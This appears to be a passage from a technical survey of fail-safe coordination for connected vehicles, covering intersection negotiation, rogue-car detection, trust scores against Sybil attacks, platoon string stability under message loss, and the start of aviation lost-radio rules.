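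Casimiro and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulation with two cars coming from opposite directions, one of which turned left across the other's path. Requests began 30 m from the center of the crossing. The researchers cut the turning car's communication when it was 11, 31 or 51 m from the center, for 1, 2 or 3 seconds. For each of the nine combinations, they tried 29 starting positions for the oncoming car and ran each ten times.

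A comparison test replaced negotiation with a risk estimator, which predicts whether the other car is about to go when it should stop, and brakes if the risk is high. The table shows how many of the 29 starting positions led to a collision with the risk estimator alone.

| Where communication stopped | For 1 s | For 2 s | For 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 m | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 31 m | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 11 m | 3 | 4 | 2 |

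Negotiation alone produced no collisions in any of the nine combinations. With both systems running, the cars collided at one starting position, when communication stopped at 11 m for 3 seconds. Casimiro and colleagues hadn't expected this and couldn't tell whether the outage had made both systems fail or the simulation had an error. The usual drawback was delay, because the oncoming car sometimes had to wait until the turning car began transmitting again.

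The result favors negotiation, but it is weaker evidence about message loss than the table suggests. The risk estimator alone also led to collisions at 5 of the 29 positions when communication worked throughout, so the outages don't explain its poor record. It often detected the danger too late for the car to stop. The simulation also included only two cars and delivered messages instantly whenever communication was working.

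### When silence means go

*Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system for small crossings where an intersection manager would cost too much. Radio contact between moving cars is too unpredictable for a dialogue, so each car repeatedly broadcasts a claim from 75 m away, giving its lane, its turn and the times at which it will enter and leave. It can cancel the claim or replace it with a new one.

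If two claims conflict, a car that has stopped at the crossing beats one that is still moving. If both cars are moving, the one that will leave earlier wins. If both have stopped, the one on the right wins. If that doesn't settle it, the one going straight wins, and any remaining tie goes to the car with the lower vehicle identification number. A car may enter after broadcasting its claim for at least 0.4 seconds if it has heard no claim that beats its own.

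This worked well in simulations of light traffic. Below 0.3 cars per second, most cars crossed without slowing down, while a four-way stop delayed each car by about 3 seconds and a traffic light by about 18. The system could handle about 0.7 cars per second, twice as many as the four-way stop.

But in this design, a car goes when it hears no competing claims, so a car whose receiver has failed also goes. In the designs by Savic and by Casimiro and their colleagues, a car that misses an expected reply holds back. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues argue that an occasional dropped message should only cause delay, since cars keep repeating their claims, but they left tests of communication failure for later.

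A rough calculation suggests that the argument depends on whether messages are lost independently or in runs. Suppose cars broadcast every 100 milliseconds and 77% of messages arrive. If losses are independent, the chance of missing four claims in a row (0.4 seconds' worth) is about 0.3%. If each loss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 17%. Cars usually have longer than the minimum, since 75 m takes more than 5 seconds at 50 km/h, but a car that changes its claim at the last moment may not.

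### Permissions that expire

A lease is a permission that expires at a set time. Without one, a car committed to waiting could wait forever if the other car's radio died. The original version of Casimiro and Schiller's protocol used leases for this reason, with a timer set to the expected length of the maneuver.

The 2019 version of the protocol drops the time limit on permissions, so a car keeps its permission until it has left the crossing. With a time limit, a car might stall inside the crossing and its permission would run out. The protocol would then let another car in, and only a separate safety system could prevent a collision.

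Leases work better for lane changes on a highway. In the system that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated, a car repeats its request every 100 milliseconds and gives up if it gets no answer within 1 second. An agreement expires 3 seconds after the planned end of the maneuver, and both cars return to normal driving. If the lane change hasn't happened by then, each car is still in its own lane, so forgetting the agreement does little harm.

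Even there, waiting for the lease to run out wastes time. When the researchers added a message for canceling an agreement early, cars spent half as long on average in failed attempts, and successful lane changes rose by 5 to 7% in moderate to fairly heavy traffic. These runs are weak evidence about the effects of lost messages, though. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same 1-second limit, failed negotiations were negligible, partly because few messages were lost.

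At a crossing, it makes sense to put a time limit on entering but not on protecting a car already inside. A car with a five-second lease could enter only within those five seconds. After the lease expired, the other cars would still wait until they received a release or could see that the crossing was clear, because the car might have entered just before the lease expired and stalled.

### Negotiated crossings in 2026

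Researchers are still developing ways for cars to cross intersections without a coordinator. *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (Varma, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes one method and cites the possibility that a coordinator will fail as one reason to avoid using one. Each car checks what it can safely do and then commits to going or yielding, and its neighbors adjust before they reach the crossing. No cars collided in the three test scenarios, and where paths conflicted, the last car left sooner than under a first-come, first-served rule.

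Wu and colleagues tested message failures more directly. In one simulation, two cars approached a crossing at conflicting times. When both had radios, the later car yielded in all ten runs, and their closest distance averaged 12.7 m. When only one had a radio, the average fell to 5.6 m and the cars touched in two of the ten runs. The results were the same when neither had a radio.

They also ran 50 scenarios with communication faults, covering several kinds of driver-assistance systems. The fault caused a safety violation that correct information would have prevented in only 7 scenarios. Adjusting the timing and other details raised this to 32. Most late or missing messages did no harm at first because the software detected or tolerated them. Its crossing warning, for instance, treats data more than half a second old as stale. Messages that arrived on time with the wrong content were more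 likely to change what a car did.

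## Intersections with a vehicle that breaks its commitments or lies

A timeout detects a car that stops sending messages, but a car can also send every message on time and then do something else. It may report that it will go straight and then turn left, or accept a slot and arrive two seconds early because its accelerator has stuck. Dresner and Stone's manager can't predict either, because its only information comes from the cars' messages. The safest approach is to assume that any car might deviate at any moment and leave enough room for it. This works, but it takes so much room that an ordinary traffic light moves more cars when traffic gets heavier.

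### Checking cars against their promises

*R2IM*, short for "robust and resilient intersection management" (Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues, 2020), describes an intersection manager built on that assumption. The manager has its own cameras at the crossing, so it doesn't have to rely on a car's own report of its position.

1. An approaching car synchronizes its clock with the manager's and sends its position, speed and intended exit lane. The manager replies with a time and a speed at which to arrive.
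2. The car plans its approach and sends the plan back, so the manager can calculate where the car should be at any moment. If a reply fails to arrive in time, the car brakes and starts over.
3. The manager regularly compares the planned position with the one its cameras report. If they differ by more than a set distance, it declares the car rogue and an emergency begins.
4. During an emergency, the manager refuses all new requests. Cars that can still stop before the crossing brake. Cars that are too close to stop carry on as planned, for the same reason as in Dresner and Stone's design.
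5. Once the rogue car has left, or a tow truck has removed it, the manager accepts requests again.

The manager doesn't need to determine why a car left its planned path. Aviral Shrivastava, who leads the lab, says in Arizona State University's *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* that such a car "just does what it does".

The manager also continuously broadcasts whether there is an emergency, even when there is none. A car that receives no broadcast before its timeout assumes there is an emergency and brakes if it still can, so a lost message has the same effect as a warning. In Dresner and Stone's experiment, a car that missed the warning kept driving.

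### How much room to leave

The manager has to choose arrival times that let it warn each car while the car can still stop. The calculation starts from the car's point of no return, the last place from which it can brake fully and stop outside the crossing. At that point, the car's center is v²/(2a) + L/2 from the edge of the crossing, where v is the car's speed, a its maximum deceleration and L its length. The simulated cars in *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Khayatian's dissertation, are 5 m long, brake at 7 m/s² and drive at up to 20.1 m/s (45 mph). At top speed, their point of no return is 20.1²/14 + 2.5, or about 31 m, from the crossing.

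Suppose car A crosses first and car B next. The manager enforces two conditions, with some extra distance for the time it takes to detect a fault and warn the cars:

- When A leaves the crossing, B must not yet have reached its point of no return. If A stops dead inside, B can still stop outside.
- When A passes its point of no return, B must be too far away to reach the crossing before A leaves it, even at top speed. If B accelerates out of control before that moment, A can still stop. If B does it afterwards, A gets out in time.

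The same spacing also protects B if A lies about its exit lane, because B stays out of the intersection until A has left.

Khayatian and colleagues prove that no cars will collide inside the crossing as long as only one is rogue at a time. If one car stopped in the middle and another ignored the emergency, nothing in the design would keep them apart. Two unrelated faults within a few seconds are unlikely, but a shared cause could turn many cars rogue at once, and attackers could coordinate. The proof doesn't cover the roads leading to the crossing, where a rogue car may still hit the one in front or swerve into oncoming traffic.

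The dissertation reports that 500 random faults over 20 hours of simulated traffic caused no crashes, though 110 of them could have. On a one-tenth scale model, the researchers made a car accelerate at different moments, and it never came within half a meter of the other car. *R2IM* (Dedinsky, 2019), a master's thesis on an earlier version of the design, compared that version with RIM, a manager from the same lab that trusts what cars report. In tests with misbehaving cars, RIM failed roughly 3 to 16% of the time, while the version in the thesis had no collisions.

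The experiment tested the cameras less severely than the cars. In the scale model, positions came from a motion-capture system accurate to the millimeter, to which the researchers added a random error of up to 10 cm. A real camera can lose sight of a car behind a truck. The manager now relies on the cameras instead of trusting the cars, and a false alarm from the cameras closes the whole crossing.

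### What the protection costs

The dissertation compared R2IM, RIM and a traffic light on the same simulated traffic. The light gave 25 seconds of green, 5 of yellow and 30 of red. R2IM always let fewer cars through than RIM. It beat the traffic light up to about 0.05 cars per second in each lane (one car every 20 seconds), but the light did better in heavier traffic. The dissertation plots R2IM's loss relative to RIM across traffic levels and doesn't reduce it to one percentage.

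A rough calculation suggests why the loss is large. When A leaves the crossing, B has to be at least 31 m away, so B needs another 1.6 seconds to arrive at top speed. A takes about 0.5 seconds to cross if lanes are 3.5 m wide. Cars can therefore enter about 2 seconds apart at best, not counting detection time. The conditions apply to successive cars whatever their directions, so even two cars going straight in opposite directions have to take turns. With one lane from each direction, about 7 cars per lane can enter each minute. A traffic light lets cars from opposite directions go at once. If they follow each other 2 seconds apart, 25 seconds of green per minute lets through about 12 cars per lane.

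In Dresner and Stone's simulated intersection, 5 cars arrived per second across twelve lanes, or 25 per lane per minute. The comparison is loose because road layouts and speeds differ, but it suggests that leaving room for any car to go rogue loses most of the benefit of coordination.

Khayatian accepts the loss because safety matters more, and rightly points out that a traffic light would not have prevented the crashes that R2IM avoided. A red light cannot stop a car whose brakes have failed. But the loss is small only where coordination brings little benefit anyway. At traffic volumes low enough for R2IM to outperform a traffic light, a four-way stop delayed cars by only about 3 seconds in VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' simulations.

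### Trust earned by behavior

R2IM pays for rare misbehavior with every car that crosses. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tried to spend the caution where it is needed by giving each car a trust score between 0 and 1. A roadside coordinator keeps checking each car's behavior, for example whether its reported movement is physically possible, and calculates:

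trust = R / (R + P + h)

R is the credit for passed checks, P is the penalty for failed ones, and h is a constant that keeps the score low until there is enough evidence. Evidence counts for less as it ages. A check that involves a second car counts for less if that car is untrusted. Every car starts with a score of zero when it arrives.

Failures weigh far more than successes. In the simulations, passing any of the four checks counted 0.6 in a car's favor, while failing one counted 1,000, 100, 50 or 1 against it, depending on the check. The table shows how this affects a car with a long clean record, assuming for illustration that h is 1 and that evidence fades by 5% per step. Under those assumptions, a new car that passes every check reaches a score of 0.9 in five steps and levels off at 0.98. Ahmad and colleagues' coordinator treats a car as trustworthy once it reaches 0.9.

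| Penalty for one failed check | Trust just afterwards | Clean steps needed to return to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | None |
| 50 | 0.48 | 48 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 107 |

Each car must keep a minimum gap of 3.78 m plus the distance it covers in 1.8 seconds, which is about 22 m at 10 m/s. The other car's trust score affects only how quickly a car may use up the space beyond this minimum. In the example rule that Ahmad and colleagues give, this spare distance may shrink at a rate proportional to both its current length and the trust in the other car. Suppose the gap is 42 m, which leaves 20 m to spare, and the rule's constant is 0.2 per second. The spare distance may then shrink by 4 m per second if the other car is fully trusted, by 0.4 m per second if trust is 0.1, and not at all if trust is zero.

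A car normally has to keep clear only of the car that passes each crossing point just before it. If the coordinator doesn't trust that earlier car, the later one must also keep clear of the car before that, and so on back to the first trusted car. This protects the later car if a supposed neighbor turns out not to exist.

In simulations with 30 cars, average travel time was 17 to 20% lower with trust scores than without. With the least weight on saving time and the most on saving energy, it fell from 30.1 to 25. But the version without scores used the same cautious setting for every car, and a less cautious one might also have been faster. The experiment shows that trust can safely relax some of the caution, but not how much of the full benefit of coordination it recovers.

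Trust scores can't detect an attacker whose lies are small enough to pass for measurement error. Ahmad and colleagues therefore have every car leave room for the largest error that could go unnoticed, which also assumes the worst, but within narrow limits. This allowance prevented collisions when they combined fake cars with slightly falsified data. Cars did collide under the older design from *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023). *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated route advice. Adjusting trust from day to day did no better than leaving it fixed when the false advice was subtle, and weakened the attack only above a certain strength.

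### When an honest car loses trust

If a car's score is at or below 0.9 and not rising, the coordinator starts an observation period. If the score never rises during that period, the coordinator treats the car as probably fake. One slip shouldn't be enough to get a car treated this way, because its score starts to recover at the next step without one.

The coordinator then moves the suspect back in the queue and lets other cars go first where it can. It doesn't tell them that the suspect's space is empty. A car may ignore or overtake the suspect only if it is close enough to see that space and its own sensors find nothing there. An honest car that is suspected therefore loses its turn, but other cars still avoid it as long as they can see it.

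Ahmad and colleagues prove that the procedure is safe even for wrongly suspected cars, but the proof assumes that cars detect what is in front of them. When they deliberately had the system flag a real car, 95% of runs ended without a collision if the cars' object detection was 85% accurate, and 99.96% did if it was 95% accurate. They report that their own scoring method never flagged a real car, so such collisions would be very rare, but they might be more common with a poorer scoring method.

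### One car with many names

The coordinator suspects fakes because of the Sybil attack, in which a single attacker poses as many participants. At a reservation crossing, the attacker can book slots for cars that don't exist, leaving real cars waiting at an empty intersection. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) describes attackers who simulate a traffic jam or flood the network with messages. Sybil attackers can also gain an unfair advantage in voting and reputation systems, according to *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026), so a trust system used as a defense could itself be attacked.

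Digital signatures don't stop one car from posing as several. The security system proposed for connected cars gives each one a set of valid pseudonyms so that nobody can track it. *RSU-Based Intrusion Detection and Autonomous Intersection Response Systems* (Yurkovich, 2022) puts the number available to an attacker at 20 or more. The attacker could sign each fake request with a different pseudonym, and every signature would be genuine.

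Detection has to rely on something harder to copy. Dedinsky's cameras check whether the car behind a request is on the road. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), robots compare the directions from which radio signals arrive, since an attacker's invented robots all transmit from the same place. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* looks for cars with suspiciously similar trajectories, but honest cars often follow the same route too.

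In Ahmad and colleagues' simulations of Sybil attacks, moving suspect vehicles back in the queue reduced average travel time to almost what it was without an attack.

### Switching to a traffic light

Yurkovich designed a crossing that coordinates at full efficiency until it detects an attack. In normal operation, a roadside manager takes bookings for 16 points inside the crossing, first come, first served, with half a second between cars at each point. When its detector reports fake requests, the manager still honors them, which Yurkovich calls being "willfully compromised". The bookings are probably fake, but if the detector is wrong, giving a slot away could put two real cars in the same place, while leaving it empty only wastes time.

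The manager keeps doing this until the fake bookings would cause more delay than a traffic light. It then lets through the cars that can't safely give up their reservations, stops everyone else, and runs signals by radio, giving each road 40 seconds of green in turn. In this mode, cars only have to receive instructions. The manager doesn't need their requests or reported positions, so it relies much less on anything an attacker might send. Reservations resume once every car that was in range when the attack began has passed.

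Yurkovich simulated a 150-second attack, with one car arriving every two seconds. Average delay during the attack was 78% lower with the defense than without it at the same crossing. That baseline is easy to beat because the undefended crossing accepts every fake booking, and the simulation covered only one scenario at a small crossing. The number of fake requests needed to trigger the switch may be a more useful result.

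| Cars arriving per second | Average delay with the traffic light | Fake requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.7 s | 5 |
| 0.3 | 10.7 s | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 s | 6 |
| 0.7 | 20.5 s | 9 |
| 0.9 | 32.9 s | 10 |

An attacker with 20 pseudonyms can therefore force the crossing into its slower mode at any of these traffic levels. It can't make delays much worse than that, because the manager switches to the light as soon as the light would be quicker. Even an attacker that stops one request short of triggering the switch causes less delay than the light would.

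The limit holds only if the attacker can't influence the simpler mode. Many modern traffic lights adjust their timing to the number of cars waiting, so fake cars can distort that timing too. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) simulated a Sybil attack on three such lights and measured a substantial effect, even though the attacker's strategy wasn't optimal. Yurkovich's signals avoid most of the problem because their timing is fixed, but the manager still gives the first green to the busiest lanes. If it counts cars by their messages, fake cars could change which lanes go first.

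This defense has a large advantage over R2IM because it adds no overhead until somebody attacks. It can wait because Yurkovich's attacker wants to cause delay, not a crash, so a few seconds of indecision mean only a few seconds of queuing. If a car accelerates out of control toward the crossing, there are only those few seconds to respond, and the room to stop has to exist beforehand. It makes sense to use worst-case spacing against dangers that develop faster than anyone can respond, and to rely on detection and a simpler mode for attacks that only waste time.

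Few designs go even this far. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (2025) notes that most work on coordinated crossings still assumes accurate information about the vehicles. In *CoSafe* (2026), a roadside unit combines the automated cars' sensor data and planned movements, then checks for collisions, cars running a stop signal, deadlocks and stalled traffic. It sends a replacement path only to the cars it judges unsafe, and the rest follow their own plans. This could avoid most of R2IM's lost capacity, but the unit relies on data that the cars upload, so it would still need some way to tell when one of them is lying.

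## Vehicle platoons that lose radio contact

A car that loses radio contact in a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together at the same speed, can't safely stop because another vehicle is a few meters behind it. Its fallback has to work while it keeps moving, whereas a car approaching a crossing can usually stop outside it. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, the platoon car should be fail-degraded, and its degraded mode takes up much more road than its normal one.

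### Following by radar and by radio

Adaptive cruise control uses radar to measure the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing, then adjusts the car's speed to keep a set gap. It works behind any car, whether or not that car has a radio, but it reacts late, and the delays add up along a line of cars. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Razzaghpour, Shahram and colleagues, 2021) points out that the third car can respond to the first only after the second has sensed the change and responded.

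Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio message, often sent ten times a second, that gives the acceleration of the car ahead. In many designs this is the intended acceleration, so the follower can start braking at almost the same moment as the car ahead. A false message could make the follower brake for no reason. Losing messages is also a problem because the radioed acceleration may supply about 80% of the total control action, according to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*.

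A controller designed by Wang, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints*, shows what remains. With radar alone, it sets the car's acceleration to

w² × e + w × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the gap error, the actual gap minus the desired gap, and w is the controller's cut-off frequency, which determines how strongly it reacts. Suppose w is 1 per second and the car ahead brakes steadily at 6 m/s². The follower matches that braking only once it is 6 m closer than desired. With radio, the follower receives the braking command in a message, and the gap error can stay near zero.

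### When a small slowdown grows

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance, such as a tap on the brakes, doesn't grow as it passes from car to car. In an unstable line, light braking at the front can turn into hard braking at the back.

Wang and colleagues derived conditions for their controller, where h is the time gap (the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed):

- With radio, the line is string stable for any h above 0.
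- Without radio, h × w must be at least √2, or about 1.41.

They also keep h × w at or below 2, because a higher value lets more sensor noise reach the controls.

Their formulas also give the size of the effect. For example, suppose w is 1 per second, the time gap is 0.5 seconds, and the front car's speed swings 1 m/s above and below its average every 11 seconds. Without radio, each car's swing is about 15% larger than the swing of the car ahead, so the tenth follower's speed swings 4.2 m/s above and below its average. With radio, the swing shrinks to 0.67 m/s by the tenth follower.

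In theory, a car could keep its half-second gap without radio by reacting more strongly, since w = 2.83 satisfies the condition. It would then brake at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, when the gap was just 1 m too short. The formulas also assume that the engine and brakes respond instantly. Real cars have delays, which is why they can't follow at a time gap of nearly zero even with a perfect radio.

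### Opening the gap

With the same illustrative numbers, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a 0.5-second gap is 15 m behind the car ahead. If its radio fails, it has to follow by radar alone, which requires a gap of 1.41 seconds, or about 42 m, when w = 1. Opening the extra 27 m takes 27 seconds if the car drives 1 m/s slower than the car ahead. At 2 m/s slower it takes 14 seconds, plus a few more to slow down and speed up again. Until the gap is long enough for string stability, any braking ahead grows as it passes down the line.

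The car could widen the gap faster, but an abrupt switch would be dangerous. If the software replaced the 15 m target with the 42 m one immediately, the controller would calculate a gap error of 27 m and, by Wang and colleagues' formula, order braking of about 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve on a dry road. The driver or software behind would then have to respond to an emergency stop on an open highway, caused only by a lost message. A sensible fallback therefore raises the target gradually, even though this prolongs the instability.

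The problem is worse if all the radios fail together, for example because of jamming or a bad software update. In a platoon of eleven cars, ten gaps have to widen, so the last car has to drop back 274 m relative to the first. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the leader, that takes more than two minutes. If every car drives 2 m/s slower than the one ahead of it, all the gaps are wide enough after 14 seconds, but the last car has to slow to 10 m/s on a road where traffic is moving at 30 m/s.

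Wang and colleagues avoid the transition by using the same time gap in every mode, because switching between gaps would set off oscillations. In their simulation of 15 cars, the gap is always 1 second and the controller changes only how strongly it reacts, so a car that loses contact doesn't need to open extra distance. The drawback, as with R2IM's worst-case spacing, is that cars keep the longer gap even when every message arrives. Here, that gap is twice the one in the half-second example.

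*Control reconfiguration for cooperative adaptive cruise control ensuring safety and comfort* runs several candidate controllers and blends their outputs, so that commands don't change abruptly when the car switches modes. This should reduce jerk, but the car still has to add the missing 27 m of following distance.

### Estimating the missing acceleration

A car that loses radio contact can keep more of its performance by estimating the information it used to receive. *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2015) presents an intermediate mode that does this.

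1. The radar measures the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Adding the follower's own speed gives the speed of the car ahead.
2. A filter estimates that car's acceleration from these measurements, using assumptions about how cars typically accelerate and brake.
3. The controller uses the estimate in place of the radioed value.

The estimate always lags a little because radar can detect braking only once the car ahead has changed speed, while a radio message can signal it before the car slows. The intermediate mode therefore needs a longer gap than following by radio, but a much shorter one than ordinary radar-only following. The table gives the smallest string-stable time gap that Ploeg and colleagues found for each mode, and the equivalent distance at 30 m/s. It also shows how long a car would need to widen the gap from 7.5 m to that distance if it drove 2 m/s slower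 than the car ahead.

| Mode | Smallest time gap | Distance at 30 m/s | Time to open the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 0.25 s | 7.5 m | None |
| Estimated acceleration | 1.23 s | 37 m | 15 s |
| Radar only | 3.16 s | 95 m | 44 s |

Estimation cuts the extra gap the car must open by about two thirds. The radar-only figure is more than twice the 1.41 seconds in the earlier example because the controller here is gentler. Wang and colleagues' condition gives 3.16 seconds when w is about 0.45.

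Ploeg and colleagues tested the intermediate mode in simulation and with real cars, and it damped disturbances noticeably better than falling straight back to radar. They also proposed a rule for switching when messages still arrive but come too late.

Other tests on real cars suggest that the 0.25-second figure is realistic with a good radio link. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers reached gaps of 0.7 seconds with simple controllers and identical cars, and about 0.25 seconds once they compensated for delays. The smallest gap it reports for a platoon with different kinds of cars is 0.3 seconds.

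With an intermediate mode, a car has at least three ways to follow, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* ranks the operating modes from most to least acceptable and has the car select the best one it can still achieve. The same approach suits software agents whose tools fail. *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* describes an algorithm that recalculates the safe distance in real time from whatever sensor data remain. The algorithm assumes that no driver is available as backup, which is reasonable at these distances, since a 7.5 m gap at 30 m/s gives a person a quarter of a second to react.

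### Losing some of the messages

Radios often fail only partially, and platoons tolerate this well. Razzaghpour and colleagues simulated strings of 5 to 25 vehicles in which each car received messages ten times a second from all the cars ahead of it. The simulations randomly dropped up to 60% of the messages. When a message was missing, the receiving car assumed the sender had kept its last reported speed.

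The study compared two spacing rules, a constant time gap of 0.8 seconds and a constant distance of 15 m. It measured how well the cars moved together by the difference in speed between the fastest and slowest cars at each moment. With 25 vehicles and 60% loss, this difference averaged 0.26 m/s under the constant time gap and 0.67 m/s under the constant distance. Both were better than following by radar alone.

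The constant distance did worse even though it kept the cars farther apart at most speeds. The lead car drove at 10 to 20 m/s, where a 0.8-second gap is 8 to 16 m. Unlike a constant distance, a time gap shrinks when the car slows, which gives each driver or controller some slack to absorb a disturbance.

But losing 60% of messages at random is much less severe than losing radio contact. A message still gets through every quarter of a second on average, and the probability of receiving nothing from a given car for a full second is only 0.6%. If losses came in bursts, as they do at crossings, the gaps would be longer.

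In *Stochastic String Stability of Vehicle Platoons via Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Acciani, Frasca and colleagues (2019) simulated 14 cars at a time gap of only 0.25 seconds. The line stayed string stable with 80% of messages lost, and performance began to deteriorate only at 90%. This result calls for the same caution, because the cars sent 100 messages a second. At 80% loss, each follower still received about 20 per second, twice as many as it would receive with no loss at the more usual rate of ten.

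The platoon's behavior depended heavily on how each car handled missing messages. Acciani and colleagues' controller uses one set of gains when a message arrives and another when it doesn't. It reacts more strongly to the messages it receives to make up for the lost ones. At 80% loss, it gives each radioed value five times the weight it would have with a perfect radio. When the researchers instead used fixed gains and filled each gap with the last value received, the platoon behaved far worse, even though it should have been stable on average.

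This design needs a good estimate of the loss rate. If it were tuned for 80% loss and the radio suddenly recovered, the car would overreact to everything the car ahead did. If the radio failed completely, there would be no messages to amplify.

Cars can also lose fewer messages by transmitting less. Radios on the same channel interfere with each other, so Wang and colleagues' platoon regularly calculates which cars should stay silent. The first car always transmits and the last never does, since no car in the platoon is behind it. For 15 cars in fairly dense traffic, the best pattern had the first three transmit, the next three stay silent, and so on down most of the line. Cars behind a silent stretch follow by radar for a while, but the remaining messages get through more reliably. The last car's largest gap error was 0.37 m, compared with 0.68 m when every car transmitted and used the same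 adaptive controller.

Interference may become a problem even in small platoons. In road experiments described in *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025), packet losses and delays rose once the platoon had more than three vehicles, although the cars still followed one another stably.

### How old the last message may be

String stability limits how disturbances grow, but cars in a smooth platoon may still be too close together for an emergency stop. In *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications*, Rodrigues da Silva and Lin (2016) derived a separate condition for avoiding collisions and proved it with a program that checks proofs. A car that meets this condition never causes a collision, though another car may still hit it from behind or cut in without leaving room.

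The follower may accelerate or brake as it likes as long as

gap > v²/(2b) − (u − B × t)²/(2B) + (A/b + 1) × (A × ε²/2 + ε × v)

Otherwise the follower has to brake. The first term is its stopping distance, where v is its speed and b the braking it is guaranteed. The second is the shortest distance in which the car ahead could stop, assuming it has been braking as hard as possible, at B, since it reported its speed u a time t ago. If B × t is larger than u, the car ahead may already have stopped, and the term is zero. The third term covers the distance the follower may use up before its next decision, where A is its maximum acceleration and ε the longest normal interval between messages.

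While messages arrive, t equals the longest possible radio delay. When they stop, t grows and the follower needs a larger gap. The table shows the required gap for two cars that were both driving at 30 m/s at the last report. The values are illustrative and assume B = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.2 seconds.

| Age of the last report | Gap needed if the follower brakes as well as the car ahead | Gap needed if it can be sure of only 6 m/s² |
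|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 m | 30 m |
| 0.5 s | 22 m | 41 m |
| 1 s | 34 m | 53 m |
| 2 s | 52 m | 71 m |
| 3.75 s or more | 64 m | 83 m |

A car following at 15 m has to start braking when the last report is about a quarter of a second old, even if it brakes as well as the car ahead. At ten messages a second, that is two or three missed messages. When delays are short, the difference in braking matters more than the radio, and a follower with weaker brakes needs more than 15 m even if the radio is perfect.

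This rule conflicts with the advice to open the gap gently. A car that brakes after a quarter of a second of silence disturbs every car behind it, and most such silences are harmless. The rule is stricter than necessary for many cars because it assumes they learn the speed of the car ahead only by radio. A radar that also measures relative speed would show whether that car has braked. The practical ways to tolerate short losses of contact are to rely on such a sensor or to keep more distance between cars from the start.

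Researchers are still working out how close vehicles in a platoon get when packet losses coincide with sudden braking. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) calculates this minimum distance for controllers that are already string stable. It also guarantees a limit on the simulation error, which matters when the vehicles may be a meter or two apart.

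*A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) found little research on the fallback controllers themselves. It proposes one that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This controller runs in parallel with the normal one, so it doesn't have to start up in the middle of an emergency.

### Short platoons at low speed

Massow and colleagues accepted that disturbances grow and chose to limit how far they can travel. They fitted production cars with a controller that keeps them less than 3 m apart as they pull away from a traffic light, so that more cars get through each green phase. In road tests, the spacing was off by less than 20 cm as the cars pulled away.

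Each car uses messages only from the car directly ahead, because messages from the front of the platoon would have to get past several vehicles and would be lost more often. A follower can also check the car ahead by radar or camera. With a constant distance and no messages from the leader, the platoon isn't strictly string stable, so it has to stay short. Each car receives a count of the vehicles ahead, adds one, and passes it on. A car whose count exceeds the limit switches to a constant time gap, which splits the platoon without a central coordinator.

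At low speed, a car that loses radio contact also has to widen its gap by less. At 10 m/s, a 3 m gap takes 0.3 seconds to cover, and radar-only following with w = 1 needs about 14 m. The car therefore has to add 11 m, compared with 27 m in the highway example. If it drives 1 m/s slower than the car ahead, this takes 11 seconds, and a short platoon has only a few such gaps to widen.

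## Aircraft that lose contact or get conflicting instructions

A car in a platoon can eventually pull over, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. In cloud, its crew can't see other aircraft, so they depend on an air traffic controller, a human coordinator who tells each crew where to fly and how high. Aviation has one fallback for radio failure and another for controller error. The fallback for controller error contributed to a collision in 2002, because two crews were following different kinds of instructions and the rules didn't clearly state which kind took priority.

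### A dead radio in cloud

A pilot flying by instruments follows a clearance, the controller's permission to fly a certain route at a certain altitude up to a point called the clearance limit. eCFR's *IFR operations*, the online text of section 91.185 of the US aviation regulations, sets out what to do if the radio fails. A pilot who is in clear weather, or reaches it later, stays in it and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the rule settles three things:

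- **Route.** The pilot flies the route in the last clearance. If the controller was steering the aircraft with compass headings, the pilot flies straight to the point or airway it was heading for. A pilot without an assigned route flies the one the controller said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan.
- **Altitude.** On each leg, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for instrument flight on that leg.
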